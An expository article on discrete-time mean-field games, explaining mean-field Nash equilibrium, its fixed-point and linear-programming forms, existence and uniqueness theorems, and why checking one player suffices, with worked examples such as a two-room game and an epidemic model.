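# Mean-field Nash equilibrium in discrete-time games: definition, ε-approximate versions and the one-player check

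## What is a mean-field game in discrete time?

A mean-field game models a very large number of identical players who make decisions over time. The other players matter to each player only through a statistical summary of the whole population, such as the share of players in each place. For example, a driver choosing between roads needs to know only how full each road will be. The term "mean field" comes from statistical physics, where it refers to replacing the many separate influences on one particle with a single average influence. In discrete time, the players act at separate steps, numbered 0, 1, …, T. Most of the theory below also assumes that each player has finitely many possible states and actions.

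The model simplifies an ordinary game with finitely many players, so it helps to build that game first, starting with one player.

### One player alone

A player acting alone faces a Markov decision process. At each time t, the player is in some state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward r_t(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability P_t(s′ | s, a). The initial state has a known distribution μ_0. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend on the current state and action but not on how the player got there.

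A policy π is a rule giving, for each time and each state, the probability of each action; π_t(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in state s at time t. Its value is the expected total reward

J(π) = E[ r_0(s_0, a_0) + r_1(s_1, a_1) + … + r_T(s_T, a_T) ].

With a finite horizon T the player can find the best policy by working backwards. At time T the best action is simply the one with the highest immediate reward. At any earlier time, the best achievable total from state s is

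V_t(s) = max over a of { r_t(s, a) + Σ_s′ P_t(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′) }.

The player fills in one number per state per time step, and at least one optimal policy involves no randomisation at all.

Many authors use an infinite horizon instead and multiply the reward at time t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that the infinite sum stays finite. If rewards and transitions do not change over time, then under suitable conditions some optimal policy is also the same at every step. Many also minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which changes only the sign.

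### N players who see each other as a crowd

Now suppose there are N players, all with the same states, actions and reward function. Let the empirical distribution ν_t^N(s, a) be the fraction of players who are in state s and take action a at time t. Summing it over actions gives μ_t^N(s), the fraction of players in state s. Rewards become r_t(s, a, ν_t^N) and transition probabilities become P_t(s′ | s, a, ν_t^N). Both depend on the other players only through ν_t^N, so a player's rewards and transition probabilities stay the same if two other players swap states and actions.

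Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, give an epidemic as an example. Each player is either susceptible or infected, and at each step either keeps a perfect distance or socialises. A susceptible player can catch the disease only by socialising, and does so with probability w·μ(infected), where w is a constant between 0 and 1. Infected players recover with a fixed probability whatever they do. Distancing and being ill both reduce a player's reward. In this model the crowd affects the transitions directly and rewards only indirectly. In others, such as congestion models, the crowd enters the reward itself.

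Authors differ on whether the crowd a player faces includes that player. Guo and Laurière include the player in the empirical distribution, while Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, count only the others. The two versions differ by at most 1/N in any entry, so the choice matters little when N is large, but it changes the exact numbers in a small game.

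A more restrictive assumption is that initial states, randomised choices of action and the random part of state transitions are all independent across players. This excludes a shock common to everyone, such as a storm that slows every driver at once. Adlakha and colleagues point out that their large-population results depend on this exclusion.

The standard solution concept for such a game is the Nash equilibrium. Write J^i(π^1, …, π^N) for player i's expected total reward when the players use the policies π^1, …, π^N. These policies form a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise their own J^i by changing their own policy while all the others keep theirs. They form an ε-Nash equilibrium if, for every player i,

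(best J^i available to i against the others' policies) − (J^i as things stand) ≤ ε.

ε is measured in the same units as the reward r, and a Nash equilibrium is the case ε = 0. According to *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026), the economist Roy Radner explicitly introduced the approximate version. He wanted to model approximately rational behaviour in large economic systems, particularly markets with a few competing firms, where exact best responses may be unrealistic.

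Neither definition requires the outcome to be good for the group. Guo and Laurière illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, which fits their framework as a game with one state, one time step and a reward that depends on the fraction of players who confess. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players confess and receive −3 each, though each would have received −1 if both had kept silent.

### Why a large N makes exact equilibria hard

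With finitely many states, actions and time steps, the N-player game has at least one Nash equilibrium if each player can condition their action on every player's current state, but finding one can be difficult.

If 100 players can each be in one of 2 states, a policy has to cover 2^100 joint states, more than 10^30. When the players are symmetric, each needs to know only their own state and the number of others in each state. That reduces the count to 200 cases per time step, but with 10 states there are still about 39 trillion. These counts cover only one player's decision problem when the other players' policies are already known. In an equilibrium, those policies are not known in advance, because each has to be optimal against the rest.

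Adlakha and colleagues describe two obstacles. One is this growth in computation, and the other is that a firm in a market of thousands is unlikely to track the exact position of each competitor. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, likewise object that the usual Nash strategies require every player to have full information about all the others.

Exact Nash equilibria remain hard to analyse even when players have less information. In *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016) study players who observe only their own state and the empirical distribution, and note that no general theory establishes the existence of Nash equilibria, or characterises them, under that restriction. Djete and Touzi (January 2026) still start from the observation that exact equilibria quickly become intractable as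 the number of players grows.

### Replacing the crowd by a flow

The average behavior of a large population varies less than the behavior of each player. Suppose each of N players independently goes right with probability one half. The share who go right is random, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1/(2√N), which is 0.05 for 100 players and 0.005 for 10,000. If the population is large enough, a player loses little by treating the share as 0.5.

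In a game with several steps, the players are not quite independent, because one player's move at time 0 affects everyone else's later rewards and transitions. Probabilists call the results for this situation "propagation of chaos". Roughly, if the players influence one another only weakly and through the average, then as N grows, the players in any small group become almost independent of one another and the empirical distribution approaches a non-random limit.

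The mean-field game takes that limit as its starting point. In place of the random ν_t^N it has a fixed distribution ν_t over state-action pairs for each time. The whole sequence ν = (ν_0, …, ν_T) is the mean field, or population flow. A representative player, meaning one typical member of the population, then faces the problem of maximising

J(π; ν) = E[ r_0(s_0, a_0, ν_0) + … + r_T(s_T, a_T, ν_T) ],

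where the next state after time t has distribution P_t(· | s_t, a_t, ν_t). With ν held fixed this is an ordinary Markov decision process. The flow is a known input that varies with time, like a timetable of how crowded each road will be at each hour, and the player takes it as given because one person among infinitely many has no weight in it.

Since the flow is known in advance, the player gains nothing from observing the crowd and needs only a decentralised policy, one that depends only on the time and the player's own state. In the example with 10 states, this reduces the number of cases per time step from 39 trillion to 10.

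The flow itself has to come from somewhere, and it comes from the policy that the population uses. If everyone uses π, then the state distribution starts at μ_0^π = μ_0 and evolves step by step:

ν_t^π(s, a) = μ_t^π(s) · π_t(a | s),

μ_{t+1}^π(s′) = Σ_{s,a} ν_t^π(s, a) · P_t(s′ | s, a, ν_t^π).

The first line splits the players in each state among the actions, and the second moves them to their next states. The flow is deterministic, although each player's path is random. A policy therefore determines a flow, and the flow determines which policies are optimal. A mean-field Nash equilibrium is a policy that is optimal against the flow it generates.

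As Yang (2015) explains in *A Link between Sequential Semi-anonymous Nonatomic Games and their Large Finite Counterparts*, the flow equations are part of the definition of the infinite game, not a theorem about infinitely many random players. The individual transition probabilities only motivate the equations. A rigorous law of large numbers for a continuum of independent players requires delicate mathematics. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, count avoiding this issue as a main advantage of the mean-field formulation, which models only a representative player and a distribution.

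The flow is simpler in some variants. A static game has a single decision and no states to evolve. In a stationary game, the population distribution stays constant over time even though individuals keep moving between states, and players optimise against that one distribution. Adlakha and colleagues use the stationary version to study industries with many firms. It suits long-run questions, but Yang cautions that it does not fit inherently transient problems, such as firms setting prices while their inventories change. The finite-horizon game with a changing flow covers such cases, but it requires a policy and a distribution for every time step.

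### Where the idea came from

Game theorists studied games with infinitely many players well before they used the term "mean field". *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (Schmeidler, 1973) extended Nash's existence theorem to a continuum of players and showed that, under a restriction on the payoffs, an equilibrium exists in which the players do not randomise. "Nonatomic" means that no single player has positive weight. These games had a single period and no evolving states.

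Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal added time in 1988 with what they called anonymous sequential games. A continuum of players interact over many periods, each with their own state, and payoffs and transitions depend on the joint distribution of states and actions. This is in substance a discrete-time mean-field game, though the name came almost two decades later. Jovanovic and Rosenthal proved that an equilibrium exists when the population distribution evolves without randomness, and Bergin and Bernhardt (1989) extended the result to populations subject to common shocks.

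The name and most of the later literature came from continuous-time work by two groups at about the same time. Huang and colleagues, who were engineers, treated the population's distribution as an outside signal, solved one agent's control problem against it, and required that the resulting behaviour reproduce the signal. They called this the Nash certainty equivalence principle. Lasry and Lions (2006) instead started with Nash equilibria among N players in long-run stochastic problems and derived the limiting equations as N goes to infinity. In their 2007 survey, *Mean field games*, they explain that they chose the name by analogy with statistical mechanics and physics.

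Gomes, Mohr and Souza (2009), in *Discrete mean field games*, brought the Lasry–Lions approach to discrete time and finitely many states. Agents choose their transition probabilities to minimise a cost that depends on the fraction of agents in each state. A solution consists of a distribution that evolves forward from a given initial distribution and a value function computed backward from a given terminal cost. The paper leaves open how well the model describes a finite population.

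Saldi and colleagues studied that question for a much broader class of discrete-time games, with general state spaces, an infinite discounted horizon, and a population that influences transitions as well as costs. They proved that a mean-field equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions, and that its policy is an approximate equilibrium of the N-player game when N is large enough.

### The two-room game

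For example, suppose a game has two rooms, left and right, and two times, 0 and 1. All players start in the left room. At time 0 each player either stays or moves to the right room. Moving reduces the player's payoff by 0.2. At time 1 each player receives 1 minus the share of players who are in the same room.

In the notation above, the states are left and right, T = 1, and μ_0(left) = 1. The reward at time 0 is 0 for staying and −0.2 for moving. The reward at time 1 is 1 − μ_1(s) for a player in room s, and actions at time 1 have no effect. Transitions are deterministic and do not depend on the crowd, so the players affect one another only through the reward at time 1.

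Suppose there are ten players and three move. The right room then holds 0.3 of the population, and each player who moved gets 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5. The left room holds 0.7, and each player who stayed gets 0.3.

In the mean-field version, a policy is described by a single number p, the probability of moving at time 0. If everyone uses it, the share in the right room at time 1 is exactly p and the share in the left room is 1 − p.

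## When is a policy a mean-field Nash equilibrium?

A policy π̂ is a mean-field Nash equilibrium (MFNE) if a player in a population where everyone uses π̂ can do no better than to use π̂ too. Writing ν^π̂ for the flow that π̂ generates, the condition is

J(π̂; ν^π̂) ≥ J(π; ν^π̂) for every policy π.

The same flow stands on both sides. The player compares π̂ with every alternative while the crowd carries on as before.

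It is often convenient to treat the flow as a separate object ν̂ and split the definition into two conditions, as Guo and Laurière do:

- Optimality: π̂ is a best response to ν̂, meaning that no policy has a higher value J(·; ν̂).
- Consistency: ν̂ is the flow that results when everyone uses π̂.

Each condition is easy to satisfy alone, since every flow has a best response and every policy generates a flow, but it is harder to satisfy both at once. In the two-room game, moving is the best response to a population that stays put, but if everyone moves, the flow is different.

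### Solving the two-room game

Suppose a share p of the population moves to the right room. A player who stays shares the left room with 1 − p of the population and receives 1 − (1 − p) = p. A player who moves receives 1 − p − 0.2 = 0.8 − p. Moving is better when 0.8 − p > p, which means p < 0.4. The best response is therefore to move for certain if p < 0.4 and to stay for certain if p > 0.4. If p = 0.4, both choices give 0.4, and every probability of moving is a best response.

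In equilibrium, some best response to p must produce a share p of players who move. If p were below 0.4, every player would want to move and the share would be 1. If p were above 0.4, every player would want to stay and the share would be 0. At p = 0.4, moving with probability 0.4 is one of the best responses, and it produces a share of 0.4. This is the only equilibrium, and each player's value is 0.4.

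Neither deterministic policy is an equilibrium, so the game has none unless players may randomise. If all players stay, each receives 0, but a single player who moved would receive 0.8. If all move, each receives −0.2, but a single player who stayed would receive 1.

A player who faces a known flow always has a best policy without randomisation, and in equilibrium each player would also receive 0.4 by staying for certain or by moving for certain. The randomisation is needed for consistency. All players start in the same room and use the same policy, so a deterministic policy would send them all to the same place, and only a random one can divide them between the rooms.

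The equilibrium is also not the best policy for the group. If a planner chose one p for everyone, each player would expect

(1 − p)·p + p·(0.8 − p) = 1.8p − 2p²,

which is highest at p = 0.45, with a value of 0.405. But at p = 0.45 staying pays 0.45 and moving pays only 0.35, so each player would rather stay. The planner maximises J(π; ν^π), where the flow changes along with the policy, while a player in the game maximises J(π; ν) with ν held fixed. Laurière and colleagues call the planner's problem mean field control. They measure the gap by the price of anarchy, the best value the planner can reach divided by the value of the worst equilibrium. Here it is 0.405/0.4, or about 1.01.

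### The equilibrium as a fixed point

In a general game, the two conditions correspond to two calculations that run in opposite directions in time.

The flow map M takes a policy π to the flow M(π) = ν^π obtained by running the flow equations of the previous section forward from μ_0.

The best-response map BR takes a flow ν to the set BR(ν) of policies that maximise J(·; ν). To find a member of this set, work backward from time T, as for a player alone. Let Q_t^ν(s, a) be the highest total reward that a player can expect from time t onwards after taking action a in state s. Then

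Q_T^ν(s, a) = r_T(s, a, ν_T),

Q_t^ν(s, a) = r_t(s, a, ν_t) + Σ_s′ P_t(s′ | s, a, ν_t) · max over a′ of Q_{t+1}^ν(s′, a′).

A policy is a best response if, at every time and in every state, it gives positive probability only to actions with the highest Q. In the two-room game, Q_1 is 1 minus the share of players in the room. This gives Q_0(left, stay) = p and Q_0(left, move) = −0.2 + (1 − p), which are the payoffs above.

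A policy π̂ is an MFNE if and only if

π̂ ∈ BR(M(π̂)).

Such a policy is a fixed point of the flow map followed by the best-response map, meaning that this combined map sends the policy to a set that contains it. The policy has to belong to the set rather than equal the output because several actions may tie for the best. In the two-room game, the combined map sends p = 0.4 to the whole interval from 0 to 1, which contains 0.4.

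The equilibrium generally cannot be solved one time step at a time, because the flow at time t depends on what players did before t, while the best action at time t depends on the flow after t. Applying the two maps in turn may also fail. In the two-room game, this alternates between "all stay" and "all move" forever.

### Policies, pairs and occupation measures

Authors write the same equilibrium in three ways. The condition π̂ ∈ BR(M(π̂)) mentions only a policy. Saldi and colleagues define the equilibrium as a pair (π, μ) with

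π ∈ Φ(μ) and μ = Λ(π),

where Φ(μ) is the set of policies that are optimal against the flow μ and Λ(π) is the flow that π generates. They need only the flow of states, because in their model players react to where others are and not to what others do. The pair contains no more information than the policy, since anyone who knows π can compute Λ(π). In a one-shot game the pair is plainly redundant. The flow is then just the distribution of actions, which is the policy itself, and the condition shrinks to π̂ ∈ BR(π̂).

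Saldi and colleagues also let a player's action depend on the player's entire past, and they prove that against any fixed flow, policies that use only the current state do as well as policies that use the full history. Moreover, for any history-dependent policy, some policy based on the current state generates the same flow of states. An MFNE in the narrower class is therefore still an equilibrium when players can use their full history. They also remark that mean-field games are "not games in the strict sense". Mean-field games are instead control problems for a single agent, with a constraint on the distribution of that agent's state.

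The third form drops the policy and keeps the flow. Let d_t(s, a) be the probability that the representative player is in state s and takes action a at time t. This d is the player's occupation measure, and the expected total reward is linear in it. Against a fixed flow ν, the player's problem becomes the linear program

maximise Σ_t Σ_{s,a} d_t(s, a) · r_t(s, a, ν_t)

subject to

Σ_a d_0(s, a) = μ_0(s),

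Σ_a d_{t+1}(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} d_t(s, a) · P_t(s′ | s, a, ν_t),

d_t(s, a) ≥ 0.

The constraints ensure that d starts from the initial distribution and then follows the transition probabilities. Guo and Laurière show that ν is an equilibrium flow exactly when d = ν solves this program. For a fixed ν, the program is linear. Finding an equilibrium is harder because ν is unknown and the rewards and transition probabilities depend on it.

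In the two-room game, let q be the player's own probability of moving. The objective is (1 − q)·p + q·(0.8 − p). At p = 0.4 it equals 0.4 for every q, so every q solves the program. The solution that matches the flow is q = 0.4.

A flow determines the policy through π_t(a | s) = ν_t(s, a)/μ_t(s) wherever μ_t(s) > 0. If no one reaches state s at time t, any choice of π_t(· | s) is consistent with the flow.

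The theory of linear programming also supplies a simple test. A flow that satisfies the flow equations is an equilibrium if and only if

ν_t(s, a) · ( max over a′ of Q_t^ν(s, a′) − Q_t^ν(s, a) ) = 0 for all t, s and a.

In words, every action that a positive share of the population takes must be among the best available. One can therefore search for equilibria by guessing which actions the population uses and checking each guess. Guo and Laurière point out that if transitions do not depend on the population and rewards are linear in it, each guess leaves only linear equations and inequalities to solve. The two-room game is of this kind, and at time 0 it allows three guesses:

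- Only staying is in use. Then p = 0, and staying must pay at least as much as moving. It pays 0 against 0.8, so this fails.
- Only moving is in use. Then p = 1, and moving pays −0.2 against 1, so this fails.
- Both are in use. Then both must pay the same, which gives p = 0.8 − p and p = 0.4.

The number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of states, actions and time steps, so the method suits only very small games.

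### A population that stands still

In the stationary version of the equilibrium, one distribution μ̂ replaces the whole flow. The horizon is infinite, and rewards and transitions do not vary with time. The policy π̂ depends only on the player's state. Consistency now means that μ̂ reproduces itself,

μ̂(s′) = Σ_{s,a} μ̂(s) · π̂(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, μ̂),

and optimality means that π̂ maximises the expected sum of γ^t r(s_t, a_t, μ̂) for a player whose initial state has distribution μ̂. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, define both versions and call the stationary form of consistency "stability".

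| | Time-varying | Stationary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon | Usually finite | Infinite |
| Initial distribution | Part of the game's description | Part of the solution |
| Crowd | One distribution for each time | One distribution |
| Policy | May change with time | The same at every time |
| Consistency | The flow follows from μ_0 and the policy | The distribution reproduces itself |

The initial distribution makes the largest difference. If a population starts away from μ̂, its distribution will usually change, and so will the reward for the same action in the same state. As Laurière and colleagues note, the best policy then generally depends on time even if the rules of the game do not. A stationary equilibrium describes a population that has already settled, and does not establish whether a population that starts elsewhere would reach the same distribution.

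The epidemic model from Guo and Laurière shows what can happen when the initial distribution is part of the solution. Let m be the infected share. Suppose that a susceptible player who socialises becomes infected with probability 0.8m, and that an infected player recovers with probability 0.4. If everyone always socialises, the infected share at the next step is

0.6m + 0.8m(1 − m).

This equals m if m = 0 or m = 0.5, so one policy has two self-reproducing distributions. To check optimality, suppose distancing costs 0.5 per step, illness costs 1 per step, and γ = 0.9. If m = 0, socialising carries no risk and is optimal. If m = 0.5, a susceptible player who socialises becomes infected with probability 0.4. Let D be the value of being susceptible minus the value of being infected. An infected player has a 0.6 chance of being infected at the next step, against 0.4 for a susceptible player,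 so D = 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × D, or about 1.22. The expected loss from socialising is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 1.22, or about 0.44, which is less than the 0.5 that distancing costs. Infected players have no reason to distance, because their chance of recovery does not depend on it. "Everyone socialises" is therefore a stationary equilibrium both with no disease and with half the population ill.

The time-varying game does not have this ambiguity, because a policy and an initial distribution determine a single flow. If 10% of the population is infected at the start and everyone socialises, the infected share is 13.2% at the next step and keeps rising towards one half.

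Laurière and colleagues describe a compromise between the two versions, in which players respond to the discounted average (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t μ_t of the population's distributions over time. This average still depends on μ_0, but it is a single distribution, so the policy need not change with time.

Some papers replace the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step. Saldi (2020) proves in *Discrete-time average-cost mean-field games on Polish spaces* that an equilibrium exists in that setting, under stronger conditions than the discounted case needs. One condition is that a player has some minimum chance of landing in the same part of the state space, whatever the player's state and action and whatever the crowd. This helps ensure that the player's state settles into one long-run distribution when the crowd is fixed.

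### Why an equilibrium exists

Some games have no MFNE. For example, suppose each player chooses once between going to a bar and staying at home. The bar pays 1 if at most half the population goes and 0 otherwise, and home pays 0.5. If at most half goes, everyone prefers the bar, so the share going should be 1. If more than half goes, everyone prefers home, so the share should be 0. No share is consistent with the best response to it, even if players randomise.

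The problem is the jump in the bar's payoff at one half. If the payoff instead fell continuously from 1 to 0, however steeply, it would equal 0.5 at some share, and that share would be an equilibrium. Guo and Laurière prove that a game with finitely many states, actions and time steps has at least one MFNE if every reward r_t(s, a, ν) and every transition probability P_t(s′ | s, a, ν) is continuous in ν. Ordinary continuity is therefore enough in this setting, although Yardim and colleagues describe Lipschitz continuity, which also limits how fast these functions may change, as a minimal assumption for existence.

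The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Let X be a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in a finite-dimensional space, and let Γ assign to each point x of X a non-empty convex subset Γ(x) of X. Suppose also that Γ has a closed graph, meaning that if x_n → x and y_n → y, with y_n in Γ(x_n) for every n, then y is in Γ(x). Then some point x of X belongs to Γ(x).

Here X is the set of policies. Γ(π) cannot simply be the set BR(M(π)) of all best responses, because that set need not be convex. Suppose two routes are equally good, provided that a player on the second route turns the correct way at a junction. Taking the first route and turning the wrong way at the junction is a best response, since the player never reaches the junction. Taking the second route and turning the correct way is also a best response. But an equal mixture of these two policies reaches the junction half the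 time and then turns the wrong way half the time, so it is worse than both.

Guo and Laurière therefore let Γ(π) be a smaller set, containing the policies that use only actions with the highest Q at every time and in every state, including states the player never reaches.

1. The set of policies is closed, bounded and convex, because a policy is a list of probability distributions over actions.
2. Γ(π) is not empty, because among finitely many actions at least one has the highest Q.
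3. Γ(π) is convex, because a mixture of two policies that use only best actions also uses only best actions.
4. Γ has a closed graph. The flow depends continuously on the policy, since the forward equations only add and multiply continuous functions, and by backward induction Q depends continuously on the flow. Suppose policies π_n converge to π, and policies π̃_n in Γ(π_n) converge to π̃. If π̃ uses some action, then π̃_n also uses it for all large n, so the action is optimal against the flow of π_n. By continuity it is still optimal against the flow of π.

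The fixed point is a policy that is optimal against its own flow, which is an MFNE.

Saldi and colleagues deal with convexity differently, using a technique that Jovanovic and Rosenthal developed for anonymous sequential games. They apply Kakutani's theorem to distributions over state-action pairs instead of policies. For a given flow ν, they consider every sequence of distributions with the state distributions that ν leads to and all its weight on state-action pairs that are optimal against ν. Any average of two such sequences is another one, so the set of them is convex. This approach covers an infinite horizon and very general state spaces, provided that costs and transitions are continuous and do not grow too fast.

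The two-room game shows why convexity matters. If players could not randomise, the only best responses to p = 0.4 would be 0 and 1, so 0.4 would not be a fixed point. Models of industries and of the wider economy often rule out randomisation. *Mean Field Equilibrium* (Light and Weintraub, 2019) uses deterministic strategies and avoids this problem by assuming that each player has only one optimal strategy against any given population. Light and Weintraub note that suitable concavity conditions on profits and transitions guarantee this. The assumption is reasonable for a firm choosing how much to invest from a continuous range, but not for a player choosing between two rooms.

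A second existence theorem in Guo and Laurière uses Banach's fixed-point theorem. It assumes that each flow has exactly one best response, and that a change in the flow produces a sufficiently smaller change in the best response. The equilibrium is then also unique, but very few finite games satisfy these assumptions. A unique best response must be deterministic, and a finite game has only finitely many deterministic policies, so a best response that varies continuously with the flow must be constant. The theorem therefore applies only if one policy is best for every flow, as in the paper's example, where one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0.

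Kakutani's theorem applies much more widely, but it gives no method for finding an equilibrium. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game with finitely many players.

### When there is only one

The best-known condition for uniqueness is due to Lasry and Lions. In the version that Guo and Laurière use for discrete time, it has two parts. Transitions must not depend on the population, and for every time t and any two different distributions ν and ν′ over state-action pairs,

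Σ_{s,a} ( r_t(s, a, ν) − r_t(s, a, ν′) ) · ( ν(s, a) − ν′(s, a) ) < 0.

Each term multiplies the change in a reward by the change in the share of players who collect it. The inequality requires that, on balance, rewards fall where that share grows.

Congestion rewards satisfy it. Let r_t(s, a, ν) = r_t^0(s, a) − λν(s, a) with λ > 0, so that each state-action pair has a basic reward and becomes less attractive as more players use it. The basic rewards cancel, and the sum becomes

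−λ Σ_{s,a} ( ν(s, a) − ν′(s, a) )²,

which is negative whenever ν and ν′ differ.

The proof of uniqueness is short. Suppose (π, ν) and (π′, ν′) are two equilibria with different flows. Since each policy is optimal against its own flow,

J(π; ν) − J(π′; ν) ≥ 0 and J(π′; ν′) − J(π; ν′) ≥ 0.

Transitions do not depend on the crowd, so a player who uses π has the occupation measure ν in either population, and a player who uses π′ has ν′. Each J is therefore a sum of rewards weighted by ν or ν′. Adding the two inequalities and collecting terms gives

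Σ_t Σ_{s,a} ( r_t(s, a, ν_t) − r_t(s, a, ν′_t) ) · ( ν_t(s, a) − ν′_t(s, a) ) ≥ 0.

But the Lasry–Lions condition makes this sum negative, so two equilibria cannot have different flows.

The theorem is about the flow, but it also determines the policy in every state that the population reaches, because the policy there is ν_t(s, a) / μ_t(s). Two equilibrium policies can therefore differ only in states that no one visits.

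The two-room game does not quite meet the condition, because the rewards at time 0 do not depend on the crowd, so their part of the sum is 0 instead of negative. The proof still works because it needs only the total over all times to be negative. For two shares p and p′, the rewards at time 1 contribute −2(p − p′)², which confirms that p = 0.4 is the only equilibrium share.

The transition part of the condition is harder to relax. If infection or traffic delay depends on the crowd, the same policy produces one occupation measure in the population ν and another in ν′, and the terms no longer combine. *A uniqueness result for finite-state mean field games with non-separable Hamiltonian* (2026) treats this case in continuous time and notes that the Lasry–Lions argument does not apply directly. *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games* (2025) proves existence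 and uniqueness for discrete-time games with finitely many states if the time horizon is short, where "short" refers to elapsed time, not the number of decisions.

Light and Weintraub give a different condition for a stationary equilibrium to be unique, based on how players move between states. In their models a higher state, such as a larger factory or a better product, is better for the player. Under mild technical conditions, the equilibrium is unique if players are more likely to reach a high state next period when their own current state is high, and less likely when other players' states are high. Roughly, suppose there were two equilibria, one with a stronger population. Each player in that population would face tougher rivals, invest less and tend to reach a lower state, so the population could not stay stronger. Light and Weintraub state that the Lasry–Lions condition does not hold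 in their applications, so the two results cover different games.

### When there are several

Uniqueness can fail if players want to be where others are. Suppose each player chooses once between A and B, and let x be the share of the population that chooses A. Action A pays 2x and action B pays 1 − x. A is better when 2x > 1 − x, which means x > 1/3. The game has three equilibria:

- x = 0. Everyone chooses B and receives 1. A single player who switched to A would receive 0.
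- x = 1/3. Both actions pay 2/3, so choosing A with probability 1/3 is a best response, and it reproduces the share.
- x = 1. Everyone chooses A and receives 2. A single player who switched to B would receive 0.

The rewards are continuous in x, so the existence theorem applies, but the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition fails because each action's reward increases as more players choose it. For two shares x and x′, the Lasry–Lions sum is 2(x − x′)² + (x − x′)² = 3(x − x′)², which is positive when x ≠ x′.

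All three equilibria meet the definition, even though they are worth 1, 2/3 and 2 to each player. When everyone plays B, all players would be better off if the whole population moved to A. But the definition covers only changes by a single player, and a player who moves to A alone loses 1. The equilibrium at x = 1/3 is worth the least, but no player can improve on it alone either.

The same thing happens in games with several time steps. Guo and Laurière describe a herd of animals that choose among several locations and are safest together. If the whole herd is at location i, an animal there receives a reward r^i at each step, and an animal alone at any other location receives nothing. Guo and Laurière show that gathering at a location with the highest reward is an equilibrium, so the game has several equilibria if several locations tie for the highest. The game can also have several equilibria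 without a tie. If the reward is 3 at one location and 1 at another, a herd at the poorer one is also in equilibrium, because an animal that left for the better one would be alone there and receive 0.

Multiple equilibria make a model's predictions less definite. Light and Weintraub note that economists often use these models to predict how an industry would respond to a new policy. Before their uniqueness result, researchers mostly studied whichever equilibrium their algorithm selected, or one with a particular structure, and the predicted response often depended on that choice.

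## Why is it enough to check one player?

A Nash equilibrium among N players requires N inequalities, one for each player who might change policy, while an MFNE requires only one, although it describes infinitely many players. Two separate facts make this possible.

Identical players who use the same policy all face the same choice when they consider leaving it, so if one of them cannot gain, no other can. This symmetry reduces the inequalities to one, and it holds exactly even with two players. The remaining inequality is easy to check because one player among infinitely many does not affect the flow, so a player who considers leaving the policy faces an ordinary Markov decision process. This negligibility holds exactly only in the infinite game.

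### Symmetry

Suppose N players all use π. Write J^i(π′ | π) for player i's expected total reward if i switches to π′ while the others keep π. Now exchange the names of players i and j. The rewards, transition probabilities and starting distribution do not depend on names, and the empirical distribution ν_t^N only counts how many players are in each state and take each action. After the exchange the game is the same as before, except that j is now the player who uses π′. Hence

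J^i(π′ | π) = J^j(π′ | π) for all players i and j and every policy π′.

Setting π′ = π in this equation shows that all players expect the same total before anyone deviates. Each player would therefore gain the same amount by switching to π′, so the largest possible gain is also the same for everyone. Saldi and colleagues use this step to prove that the mean-field policy is an approximate equilibrium for N players. They verify the inequality only for Agent 1, because costs and transition probabilities are the same for all agents.

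For example, suppose ten players are in the two-room game and all of them stay. Each receives 0. If one player moved to the right room, that room would hold a tenth of the population, and the player would receive 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. The gain is the same for every player, and the argument doesn't require letting the number of players go to infinity.

The symmetry argument requires all players to use the same policy. Suppose instead that three of the ten players move for certain and seven stay for certain. A player who moved receives 0.5 and would receive only 0.2 by staying, but a player who stayed receives 0.3 and would receive 0.4 by moving. We then have to check one inequality for each of the two policies, and only the one for the players who moved holds.

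Players with the same starting distribution can also find themselves in different starting states, and then they no longer face the same problem. Since J averages over the starting state, one might worry that a good average hides a player who started in a bad place and plays badly from there. In an exact equilibrium this cannot happen. Let V_0(s) be the highest total reward that a player can expect from state s against the flow, and V_0^π̂(s) the total that π̂ achieves from there. The backward recursion produces one policy that is best from every starting state at once, so the most that a player can gain on average is

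Σ_s μ_0(s) · ( V_0(s) − V_0^π̂(s) ).

No term in this sum is negative, so if the sum is 0, π̂ is optimal from every starting state that has positive probability. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, study players whose starting states are known and different. They calculate the largest gain for each starting state and then average these gains. They note that the result equals the largest average gain if a single policy is optimal from almost every starting state.

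### Negligibility

In a game with N players, a player who changes policy alters the empirical distribution in two ways. The player's own state and action have weight 1/N in it, and the change can also spread through the other players, even though they keep their policies. In the epidemic model, a player who starts to socialise and falls ill may infect others, who may infect more. The infinite game leaves out both effects because it evaluates every alternative policy against the same flow ν^π̂.

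To see why this is the right limit, suppose a share δ of the population switches from π̂ to π′ and the rest keep π̂. If transitions do not depend on the crowd, the new flow is

(1 − δ) · ν^π̂ + δ · ν^π′,

which approaches ν^π̂ as δ goes to 0. If transitions depend continuously on the crowd, this formula is no longer exact, but the flow still approaches ν^π̂. One player among infinitely many corresponds to δ = 0.

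If a share δ of the players in the two-room game move together while everyone else stays, each of them receives 0.8 − δ. A single player in a population of ten has δ = 0.1 and receives the 0.7 above, while a single player in an infinite population has δ = 0 and receives 0.8. A group with a positive share changes the flow, so the MFNE condition does not cover groups that deviate together.

Economists make the same assumption when they treat buyers and sellers as price takers. Guo and Laurière cite the Aiyagari model, where many households interact only through aggregate quantities such as the wage and the interest rate, and each chooses its consumption as if it could not affect them. In a finite market every household does affect them a little, but the effect may be negligible when the population is large. The assumption fails for a player who remains large, such as a dominant firm or a government.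 "Major-minor" mean-field games model this situation. The large player's deviation changes the flow, so that player needs a separate inequality in which the flow responds.

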